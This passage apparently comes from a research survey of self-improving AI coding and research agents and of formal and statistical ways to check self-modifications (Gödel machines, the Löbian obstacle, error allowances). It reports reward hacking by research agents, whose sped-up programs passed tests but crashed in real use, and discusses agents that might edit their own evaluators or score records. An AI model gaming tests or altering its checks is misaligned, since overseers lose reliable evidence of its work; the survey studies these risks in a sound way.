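Each improver therefore writes its own successor. In the main task, a program had to find a hidden pattern in strings of ten bits, using training examples that were sometimes wrong. With GPT-4 as the model, average performance on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds, but it fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The same loop can improve or damage itself depending on the model it uses, but we can't tell from three old models which current ones would make it improve.

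GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use standard search methods, such as genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions. One improver from the fourth round did better than the seed improver on five unfamiliar tasks. It scored 75.1 per cent on a logic problem, against 21.2 per cent for the seed, but only 22.1 against 20.6 on a problem about assigning facilities to places. This is direct evidence of a better improver, because the tests were of a program that improves other programs. Zelikman and colleagues chose one of their better improvers for the comparison, so a typical one might gain less. They also warn that an improver can get better at tasks without getting better at improving itself.

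STOP improved short programs, while *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) applied the idea to a full coding agent, SICA, which can edit its whole codebase, including its prompts. The loop evaluates each version on cost, speed and benchmark performance. SICA has no separate editor, and the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this ties the quality of each agent to the quality of its future edits.

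### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel Machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with benchmark tests and added an archive of earlier versions, so that a poor edit would not end the search.

The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the loop picked a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. A separate reasoning model usually read the record of one failed task and suggested a general improvement, which the parent wrote into its own code. Each child attempted ten tasks, and only the more promising ones attempted larger sets.

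After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to view and replace a few lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best.

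These useful engineering changes also worked with a different model and on a different benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues switched the model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. An agent evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent compared with the first agent's 20.0 per cent.

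Zhang and colleagues also ran the loop with parts removed. In one version, the first agent did all the editing. In another, each edit had to start from the latest working agent. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, later analysed the public logs of all these runs. The SWE-bench results were:

| Version of the loop | Who edits | Where an edit can start | Highest score | Average change per edit |
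|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The parent itself | Any agent in the archive | 50% | +1.1 points |
| Fixed editor | The first agent | Any agent in the archive | 39% | −0.7 points |
| No archive | The latest agent | The latest working agent | 23% | +0.1 points |

The archive made the largest difference. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents, and a loop that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

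The version with a fixed editor is the more important comparison for recursion. Its score rose from 20 to 39 per cent, so the system could make nearly two-thirds of its full gain with an editor that never improved. The remaining 11 points could be the benefit of self-editing, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret them. But each version was run only once on this benchmark, and the 1.8-point difference in the average effect of an edit is about as large as its standard error.

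### What the edits did

The logs allowed He to check whether the agents were learning from their mistakes. The loop randomly chose which failed task to show. If this feedback guided the edits, children should have fixed the chosen task more often than their parents' other failures. Across 145 edits, they fixed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the others 11.6 per cent. With this many edits, the test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points.

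The edits may still have been useful. The prompt asked for general improvements, and an edit that helps equally with every task would not help the chosen task more than the others. For instance, three different failures led to the same suggestion to let the agent edit a range of lines. But the result counts against the idea that the system improved by diagnosing its failures and fixing them.

A typical edit in the full system fixed about 7 of the 58 tasks and broke about 6. He then simulated the runs, assuming that edits varied in quality but had no benefit on average. The highest score in a simulated run was typically 51 per cent for the full system, 44 per cent for the fixed editor and 24 per cent with no archive, close to the real results. Selection among edits that don't help on average could therefore have produced the real gains. The simulation doesn't show that it did, because it took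 its spread in edit quality and its error rates from the same logs.

Higher-scoring agents did not make better edits, and the average effect of an edit fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. This does not rule out compounding, because a better agent is also editing better code, in which improvements are harder to find. Its editing skill could have risen without increasing the effect of its edits.

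He did find one benefit of self-editing, which was that more attempts produced a working agent. When agents edited themselves, the share that succeeded rose from 43 per cent in the first half of the run to 55 per cent in the second. With the fixed editor, it fell from 42 to 23 per cent, perhaps because the first agent struggled with code that had become less and less like its own. The higher success rate gave the loop more candidates to choose from, but this benefit is limited, since a rate that starts at 43 per cent can rise by a factor of only 2.3 before it reaches 100 per cent.

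He also ran controlled experiments in which small open models revised their own written instructions. When He gave Qwen3-4B a question it had failed, along with the correct answer, its revision fixed that question 52 per cent of the time and other questions it had failed 27 per cent of the time. The overall score still fell by 19 points on average, because the revisions caused the model to fail many questions it had previously answered correctly. More than half of the new errors were errors of form, such as a wrongly formatted answer. When He planted false rules in the instructions, so that many failures had the same cause, the same procedure raised the score by 5.4 points.

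A second study prevented the editor from changing the answer format and scored the results on held-out questions. Eight rounds of revision raised scores by 13 to 15 points when the instructions contained a planted error, and by less than 1 point when they didn't. Models this small are only a rough guide to current agents, but if larger agents behave the same way, a loop will improve quickly while shared, fixable faults remain and then slow down.

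### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents mainly by their own scores, on the assumption that a good coder is also a good self-editor. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing the scores that older systems used to pick parents with how well the parents' descendants eventually did. On two benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. A mediocre agent could therefore have more successful descendants than a high-scoring one.

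Their alternative is to judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The quantity they want to know is how good the best agent in the clade will be when the search ends. They estimate it from the tests so far:

clade score = tests passed by the agent and its descendants ÷ tests they attempted

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests, and its two children pass 4 and 5 of 20. Together they pass 21 of 60, so A's clade score is 35 per cent. Agent B passes only 9 of 20, but its children pass 12 and 15, so its clade score is 60 per cent. A loop that compared only the parents' own scores would favour A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B. It chooses by a weighted random draw, which gives agents with few test results a chance too.

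The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing from editing. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test every new agent straight away, even if it fails one task after another. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tests one agent on one task at a time and can return to an older agent that looks more promising. It creates a new agent only when it has enough results from the existing ones.

The clade score's correlations with later success were 0.78 and 0.63. The score has a built-in advantage because it includes some descendants' results, but a search can use those results as they arrive. On SWE-bench Verified, the new system's best agent scored 56.7 per cent, compared with 50.0 and 53.3 per cent for the best agents from the two older systems. The new system used less than half the computing time of its closest rival. SICA, one of the older systems, ran into repeated errors after using 45 per cent of its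 budget.

The clade score is a good guide for search but an imperfect measure of the ability to improve. Children inherit most of their parents' code, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, He found that a parent scoring 10 points higher than another had children scoring about 6.5 points higher. A clade can therefore score well because its founder was good at coding, good at editing, or lucky in its first few edits.

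Most successors from 2026 try to get more from each test. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes one system that combines changes from different branches of the tree and another that adds a reviewer agent to give a quick assessment before the full test. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how different agents attempted the same task and passes on the behaviors that seemed to help. The loop in the University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) uses the clade score to decide which agents to test. These changes improve a search procedure that people designed and that the agents inside the loop mostly cannot change.

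### Hyperagents and the editable improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its coding tools but not its procedure for analyzing past results and choosing what to change. Hyperagents, which some of the same researchers introduced in March 2026, can also rewrite that procedure.

Letting the system edit its own improver made little difference in coding. Zhang and colleagues report that Hyperagents gained 18 points on the full Polyglot benchmark, against 17 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The editable improver mattered more in predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, where Hyperagents typically reached 71 per cent accuracy and the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero. When the researchers adapted the older system to the task by hand, it reached 59 per cent, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. An editable improver seems to replace some of the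 manual work of adapting a system to a new field.

The mathematics-grading experiment described earlier held each improver fixed to measure its improving ability directly. The evolved Hyperagents did far better than the original, but improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine achieved no gain, so evolving for a long time was not enough by itself to increase that ability.

The evolved improvers had written themselves a tracker that compared average scores across recent generations. They had also written a memory that recorded which versions had done best, why the researchers' tests might have gone badly, and what to try next. Neither tool is specific to a subject, which probably explains why they helped on a new task.

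A longer experiment gives less support to the idea that improvements compound. Zhang and colleagues let Hyperagents keep editing their improvers for 200 rounds on the mathematics task. Those that started with an evolved improver reached a grading accuracy of 0.640, and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. The evolved improver gave an early lead, but the others had nearly caught up by the end. The scores may have been approaching a maximum, which would hide a lasting advantage. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

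### AIDE² and its ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) used a stronger starting point for comparison. The researchers work at Weco AI, which had spent two years developing a research agent by hand. The paper reports on AIDE², a system meant to produce a better agent automatically.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program, a score to raise and a fixed budget in dollars. It edits the program repeatedly and submits one solution, which the system grades on private data. The tasks include training models, solving optimisation puzzles and improving the scaffolds of other agents. In the outer loop, an editor rewrites the research agent. It reads the earlier versions and their average private grades, proposes a new version, and keeps it only if its average grade is higher than the best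 so far.

The private grades stop a research agent from winning by fitting its solutions to the score it can see. About a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the current best on the visible score. But the outer-loop editor sees the private grades and had 99 attempts to raise them, so the proper held-out test was a set of four outside benchmarks that were not used in the run.

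The run lasted eight days. The loop accepted seven of the 99 rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-engineered agent's 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. On the outside benchmarks, the results were:

| Agent | ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | FML-Bench (research code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
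| Starting version | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| Version from step 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| Final version, from step 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Human-engineered agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

The final version was far ahead of the human-engineered agent on ALE-Bench, slightly ahead on MLE-Bench and level on FML-Bench. Its lead in forecasting was large but came from three runs of a single task. Most of the progress came by step 47. The last two rewrites raised the private grade but clearly improved results on only one of the outside benchmarks.

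Many of the changes made better use of the budget. The starting version always built on its best draft so far, so it could get stuck. The final version kept several approaches going and regularly retried its best solution in a different style. It also replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary. By the end of a run, this made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks, which left money for more attempts. One addition, a rule for avoiding lucky scores, wasn't useful because it never changed which solution the agent chose.

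The loop also reduced reward hacking, although it did not select for that. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips. They counted a result as reward hacking if the program ran faster in the test but then crashed, or lost more than half of the speed-up, when they used it to train a real model. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting version to 39 per cent at step 47 and 32 per cent at the end. The human-engineered agent's rate was 39 per cent, but with only 38 cases, the difference between it and the final version is about three cases.

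These gains show that an automatic loop can match or beat two years of hand engineering on some tasks. They are not evidence of recursive self-improvement, because the human-engineered agent made every edit during the eight days, each time working on the latest accepted version.

Srikanth and colleagues tested that step separately, in what they call an ignition test. In three runs, the version from step 47 did the editing for 50 steps, starting with its own code. In three others, the human-engineered agent edited the same code. The average final grades were 0.780 with the evolved editor and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. Runs with the evolved editor got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but the researchers consider the test inconclusive because the runs varied so much.

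The version from step 47 had already beaten the human-engineered agent on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench, so this is another case in which better task performance brought no visible advantage in editing. But the test never used the simple starting version as the editor, so it doesn't compare the evolved agent with its own ancestor, which is the most important comparison for a self-improving line. The evolved agent may be a much better editor than its ancestor but no better than a strong human-built product.

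### Choosing changes without task scores

Testing takes most of the effort in all of these loops. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026), Ren, Rong and colleagues asked whether a loop could do without task scores. Their system, ELITE, proposes seven improvements to the current agent and implements each one in a separate copy. It then reads the seven resulting programs, identifies which changes are compatible, and writes a single new agent that combines them. The only tests are basic checks that the program runs and can still use its tools.

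Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with two older systems, using the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The older systems used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, to guide their search. The other two benchmarks were new to all three systems.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
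| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

ELITE did almost as well as the older systems on SWE-bench Pro without seeing any scores, and better than them on the two unfamiliar benchmarks. The older systems' large gains on SWE-bench Pro hardly carried over, which suggests that those systems had partly adapted to the 60 tasks. A variant of ELITE that picked the highest-scoring child in each round showed the same pattern in a single run, scoring 91.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0 per cent on Polyglot.

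Without the basic checks, the final agent scored 59.4 per cent on SWE-bench Pro and did much worse than the starting agent on the other two benchmarks. Apparently, a self-editing loop has to detect broken child agents, even though it can work without identifying the best one.

The timing of the gains is better evidence about recursion. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the first accepted change raised the score from 60.0 to 81.7 per cent. Four more accepted changes added only 5 points in total, and two of them made the agent worse. About four-fifths of the gain therefore came from the first change, which the agent made before it had any improvements of its own to use. Most likely, the model already knew how to build a better coding agent than the simple one it started with. A stronger starting agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, improved more gradually, from 71.7 to 83.3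 per cent over six accepted changes.

### How to measure improving separately

There is now strong evidence that self-editing loops produce agents that are better at tasks, including with tasks and models the loop never used. The evidence that these agents become better at making improvements is weaker, and the clearest examples started from very simple improvers. STOP's seed improver was a few lines of code, and the first Hyperagents had no memory of past results. Srikanth and colleagues could not find a difference between an evolved editor and a strong one. So far, these results fit better with a loop that quickly makes a poor improver good than with one that keeps compounding.

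A better test would compare frozen copies of several editors from the same run, such as the first, one from the middle and the last. Each would edit copies of the same programs, with the same model and budget. The programs should come from outside the run and range from weak to strong, so that later editors do not face harder work and no editor benefits from familiar code. Researchers would measure the results on held-out tasks before any selection. For each editor, they would record how many edits produced a working program, how many failures those edits fixed and how many correct results they broke.

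If later editors do no better on this test, the loop has improved only the agent's task performance. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, the effects of individual edits had a standard deviation of about 7 points. With that much variation, about 200 working edits per editor, a manageable number, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points between editors.

Testing only single edits would miss changes that improve results only later, which the Huxley-Gödel Machine's results suggest are common. The researchers would also need to let each frozen editor work for, say, 50 rounds and compare the best agents each editor produced. Full runs vary more, so each editor might need dozens of them. Srikanth and colleagues found even a few more runs of AIDE² too expensive, but ELITE's runs cost about $8 each. At that price, 60 runs for each of two editors would cost about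 $1,000, not counting the final tests.

Testing for compounding would also require each editor to write its own successor, which would then take the same test. If the second generation improves on the first by at least as much as the first improved on the original, at the same cost, the ability to improve is compounding over those generations. If the gains shrink, it is levelling off. The tasks would need to leave plenty of room for higher scores, because scores near the maximum could hide further gains.

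## Whether a change can be proved safe before it is made

The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems keep a change if the new version does well in tests. Tests cover only the cases someone tried, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every case. The original Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a problem-solver that deals with the outside world and may be quite poor. It also has axioms that describe the computer, the program's own code, the environment and a utility function, which measures how well the program is doing. A proof searcher looks for theorems that follow from these axioms.

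The machine changes itself in four steps:

1. The searcher writes a candidate rewrite and tries to prove a "target theorem" about it.
2. The target theorem states that switching to the rewrite at a certain moment has a higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.
3. If the searcher finds a proof, the program checks that there is still time to switch at that moment.
4. The program runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

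The target theorem has this form:

expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search

The value of continuing to search includes the value of any better rewrites the machine might find later, so a rewrite passes only if it is worth more than waiting. Similarly, someone who accepts a job only after proving that it beats looking further has already allowed for better offers. Any change the machine makes is therefore the best choice available at that moment, not just a small improvement, according to Schmidhuber's optimality theorem. The theorem also covers later changes, because a rewrite that led to harmful rewrites would have low expected utility and would not pass.

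The theorem assumes that the goal can be written as a formula and that the axioms do not contradict each other. Its guarantee holds only for the world the axioms describe. If the axioms omit that an administrator can withdraw a user's permission, the machine could prove that a rewrite is worthwhile even though it lets in users whose permission has been withdrawn.

The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve. The machine must skip any good change that it cannot prove is good, and the search for a proof may take impractically long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives less time to longer ones. If the programming language has 10 instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, the search is guaranteed to finish only within roughly 10²⁰ times that program's running time.

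Schmidhuber expected some improvements to have easy proofs. Doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, for example, takes little time and benefits the machine for as long as it runs. Proofs are much harder for most changes to a modern coding agent, because nobody has axioms for predicting how a language model with billions of weights will respond to a new prompt.

### Trusting a successor of equal strength

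An agent that builds a better agent cannot predict everything its successor will do. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) compares such an agent to the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. They did not know which moves it would make, but they understood how it searched for moves and could conclude that it was trying to win. A self-improving agent needs a similar argument about its successor. The obvious argument is that the successor takes an action only after proving it safe, and that whatever the successor proves is true.

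The second half of that argument runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be any formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves the statement φ". Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true", T must already prove φ itself:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". A theory can therefore prove "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is the false statement "0 = 1". The part in brackets then means that T never proves a contradiction. If T proves this, it also proves that 0 = 1, so only a contradictory theory can prove its own consistency.

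The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself:

1. Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ".
2. If T proves S, it also proves that it proves S, and the two together give φ. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combining this with step 2 gives "if T proves S, then φ", which is S.
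4. T has now proved S, and can prove that it has done so. By the meaning of S, it also proves φ.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) showed what this means for an AI system that modifies itself. The paper calls an agent "tiling" if the agent approves successors very similar to itself, which approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

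Suppose a coding agent called Parent is considering replacing itself with Child, a copy with a faster file search. Both agents reason in the same theory T, and both act only after proving in T that the action is safe. Parent can read Child's code and prove that if Child takes an action, T proves the action safe. To approve Child, Parent must also conclude that the action is in fact safe, so it needs to prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" for every action Child might take. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that statement about an action only if it already proves the action safe. Parent could therefore approve Child this way only if T proved that every action Child might take is safe, including deleting all the user's files.

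A sound theory contains no such proof, so Parent cannot use this argument to approve a near-copy of itself, even if Child would never make a mistake. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. It concerns trust given in advance, but if Child showed Parent the complete proof behind a particular action, Parent could check it line by line.

Gödel machines meet the same obstacle, according to Fallenstein and Soares (2014) in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They also found that a Gödel machine cannot prove that switching is strictly better than staying as it is, because it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could "prove" anything and might by luck approve the best possible plan. This casts doubt on Schmidhuber's expectation that some target theorems will be easy to prove, but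 it does not refute his theorem, which covers only what follows once the machine has proved one.

### Ways round the obstacle, and what they cost

Adding an axiom that everything provable in the enlarged theory is true makes that theory contradictory. Fallenstein and Soares show how the same kind of excessive trust leads to bad decisions even without formal logic. They imagine an agent whose only goal is that someone eventually presses a button. Waiting seems safe to the agent, because its next version will either press the button or have a sound argument that a later version will. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, and any way round the Löbian obstacle has to avoid it too.

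One method uses a series of theories that starts with standard set theory. Each later theory adds an axiom that the theorems of the previous one are true. An agent using the theory seven steps above set theory can approve a successor using the theory six steps above it, which can approve one using the theory five steps above, and so on. After seven rewrites, the latest agent uses standard set theory, and the method cannot justify an eighth rewrite.

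An endless chain is possible if the agents need to trust each other about only some kinds of statement. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory proves that the next one's proofs can be trusted for claims such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world", provided that a computation can check the claim up to any given time. But each agent has to use a different theory from its parent. Agents built on such chains cannot trust an exact copy of themselves, so they have a reason to rewrite themselves whenever they examine their own code. *Vingean Reflection* explains this problem in a set of notes on open problems from a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work took place.

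Another technique, model polymorphism, lets an agent trust exact copies of itself, though only about future decisions. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented it in HOL4, a program that checks proofs. They had to assume an infinite hierarchy of "large cardinals", sets so large that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove they exist. Many set theorists are comfortable with such assumptions, but they are an odd basis for proving that a software update is safe.

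An agent that can trust its successors may still be unable to trust results it proved earlier. The workshop notes describe an agent that proves a difficult theorem, writes the result in a notebook and reads it a week later. The agent can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true, so it has to repeat the proof or keep a copy of it.

Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not prefer to modify itself. One condition is that agents are not punished merely for how they think. Another, which the paper calls a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", is that the agent's separate choices already fit together well. But using probabilities does not automatically prevent the procrastination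 paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and others is subject to it in almost the same form.

A more practical approach is to prove less. Parent cannot prove that everything Child does will be safe, but it can prove that Child does nothing without a valid proof in T and passes the same rule on to its own successors. People who already trust T can then conclude for themselves that Child will be safe. However, no agent in the line may change T or the checker. That limit would be easy to apply to today's tools, which can improve functions such as file search without a new foundation for mathematics.

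The Löbian obstacle is therefore a serious problem for an agent that must justify changes to its own standards of proof without outside help, but a minor one for a coding tool with a fixed outside checker. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper in which Fallenstein and Soares say real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because these were then the best available formal model of reasoning about a smarter successor.

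### What Rice's theorem rules out

A second result, Rice's theorem, seems to rule out proofs of safety altogether. No procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program ever deletes a user's files. The same is true of any other property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack.

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will delete the user's files. Such a procedure could also tell whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Given a program P, one could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then deletes the user's files. The new program deletes the files exactly when P stops, so checking it for file deletion would show whether P stops.

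The theorem applies only to a checker that must give the right answer about every program, so particular programs can still be verified. If a program contains no instruction that can alter files and cannot call other software, a short proof shows that it never deletes a file. A checker can also answer "safe", "unsafe" or "cannot tell", and a loop can reject every change marked "cannot tell". This excludes some good changes, but because the tool writes its own changes, it can choose designs that are easy to verify.

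Schmidhuber answers the objection from Rice's theorem by arguing that a real machine faces only a limited number of events in its lifetime, while the theorem concerns an unlimited number. This is correct, but a finite problem can still be too large to check case by case. A program with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so verifying it depends on finding an argument that covers all the states together.

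### When AI writes the proof

Finding such proofs used to take specialists far longer than writing the software, so proving every change in a fast loop was impractical. Amin (2026) argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that language models change this because they can propose a modification together with its proof. A small, fixed program called a kernel then checks every step. The model that wrote the proof does not have to be trustworthy, because a false step fails the check whether the model made it by mistake or on purpose.

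Amin demonstrates this with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose users can change its rules while it is running. Each change needs a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, that the new rules are a "conservative extension". Roughly, this means they may add abilities but must not change existing results. One proposed change lets a number act as a command, so that "2 3 4" multiplies the three numbers and returns 24. The kernel accepts it because existing results stay the same; for example, 1 + 2 still equals 3. Another change, which would double every numerical result, has no valid proof, so it never takes effect.

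The system can also modify the rules for admitting changes, but only if another checker one level up accepts the modification. This resembles the protected "meta-level" that Lenat added to EURISKO.

Even if proofs become easier to produce, someone still has to decide what to prove. Suppose a tool has to prove that its new sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody has a complete list of conditions for writing good software.

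Conservative extension has a similar weakness. It preserves bugs along with everything that already works, because fixing a bug changes an existing result. A loop with this rule could keep adding features indefinitely without ever correcting a wrong answer.

A proof can also depend on a description of the world that later becomes false. In the access-control experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an AI system could have proved the saved-permission shortcut correct for the original environment, where permissions changed only when the token's version number did. After the rules changed, the proof would still have been valid, but it would no longer have described the real system. It would at least have listed the assumption, so that someone could check it whenever the environment changed.

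Proofs are most useful for properties that people can state exactly. For example, a proof can show that a new version cannot reach files outside its folder or edit its evaluator, or that a faster routine gives the same output as the old one. Experiments are still needed to find out whether a new prompt makes an agent more helpful.

### An error allowance for the life of the loop

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof of improvement with a statistical certificate. The loop accepts a change only if results as good as those observed would be very unlikely without a real improvement.

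A fixed standard for each change is not enough, because small risks add up: if each useless change has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one in 50 will pass 92 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues instead set a total allowance, δ, for the whole life of the loop and divide it among all future tests. If αₖ is the share for test k, then:

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

The probability that the loop ever accepts a change that brings no improvement is then at most δ, however many changes it tries, because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the chances of each error.

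If the total is 5 per cent and each test's share is half the previous one, the first test gets 2.5 per cent, the second 1.25 and the third 0.625. The sum approaches 5 per cent but never exceeds it.

To apply this to a coding agent, the evaluator could run the old and new versions on the same fresh tasks and count only the tasks on which they differ. If the change made no real difference, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss. Suppose the new version solves six tasks that the old one failed, and fails none that the old one solved. Six heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 64, or about 1.6 per cent, which is low enough for the first round but not for the second.

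Wu and colleagues also suggest dividing the total by k(k + 1) instead of halving the share each time, so later shares shrink much more slowly. The table shows how many tasks a new version would have to gain, with no losses, to pass under each rule.

| Round | Share if halved each time | Gains needed | Share if 5% is divided by k(k + 1) | Gains needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 40 | 6 | 1 in 40 | 6 |
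| 2 | 1 in 80 | 7 | 1 in 120 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 in 20,480 | 15 | 1 in 2,200 | 12 |
| 50 | 1 in 23 quadrillion | 55 | 1 in 51,000 | 16 |

Halving is simple but becomes very strict over many rounds. The slower rule gives the same overall guarantee and still accepts a clear improvement in round 50.

Losses quickly weaken the evidence that a new version is better. A version that gains ten tasks and loses four has the same net gain as one that gains six and loses none, but chance would produce a result at least as good as the first 9 per cent of the time. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, a typical edit fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. Chance would produce a result at least that good half the time, so a statistical gate would have rejected most such edits unless the loop tested them on many more tasks.

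The guarantee holds only if the loop finalizes the candidate before drawing the test tasks and counts every test, failed or successful, against the allowance. The tool must also be unable to alter the evaluator or the record of how much allowance remains. The guarantee covers only the chosen score on the chosen kind of task, so changing either requires a new argument.

Wu and colleagues tested the problem on a program that estimates areas under curves, where they could calculate the true effect of every change. They ran a simple loop 2,000 times for 40 rounds each. The loop accepted any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks. At one of the two accuracy settings, 76.5 per cent of the runs accepted at least one change that did not improve the program. This figure includes changes with no effect, so the share of runs that accepted a harmful change may be much lower.

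Strict standards also cause a loop to miss real improvements, and a loop that rejects every change still meets the guarantee. If the standard requires only that each version be nearly as good as the last, small losses can add up over many updates. Wu and colleagues cite 2021 research on this effect, known as "bio-creep", in updates to medical prediction models. If each update may lose up to 1 percentage point, 20 updates could lose 20 percentage points.

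Later research has tried to determine which constraint matters more. According to Wu and colleagues, Safe Harness, a framework from September 2026, distinguishes loops that lack good proposals from loops that lack the evidence to certify them. The two problems need different remedies, since more testing cannot help a loop that lacks good proposals.

A gate on every edit would also have blocked useful intermediate versions, such as the two lower-scoring ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. A loop can avoid this by searching freely in an isolated archive and testing only the version intended for release. Eighty rounds of search followed by one test on fresh tasks would use one share of the allowance. The certificate would show that the released version scores better than the one it replaces, but its code could still contain flaws inherited from the unchecked versions in between.

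## Whether tests stay trustworthy when a tool is optimised against them

The statistical certificate for a self-improving loop holds only if the test tasks are fresh and the tool cannot alter the evaluator. Fresh tasks are expensive to produce, so most loops score every new version on the same ones. The score can then climb for many rounds while the tool gets no better, either because the winning version was lucky or because the tool found a way to score points without doing the work. These two problems need different remedies, but a log of scores is not enough to tell them apart.

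### Luck that looks like progress

Suppose a loop produces 80 versions of a coding agent that are all equally good, and each has a 50 per cent chance of solving any task. On a test of 200 tasks, the standard error of a version's score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

Suppose 80 versions of an agent are tested on 200 tasks, and each has a true success rate of 50 per cent. If their scores are independent, the highest will be, on average, about 2.4 standard errors above the mean. The best-scoring version will therefore seem to solve 58.6 per cent of tasks, but its 8.6-point lead is due to chance. On a test of 60 tasks, the lead would be nearly 16 points. The effect is smaller in practice because versions of one agent tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the lead on 200 tasks is about 6 points.

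This is a different problem from selecting the best of several random edits with accurate tests, because here nothing has improved.

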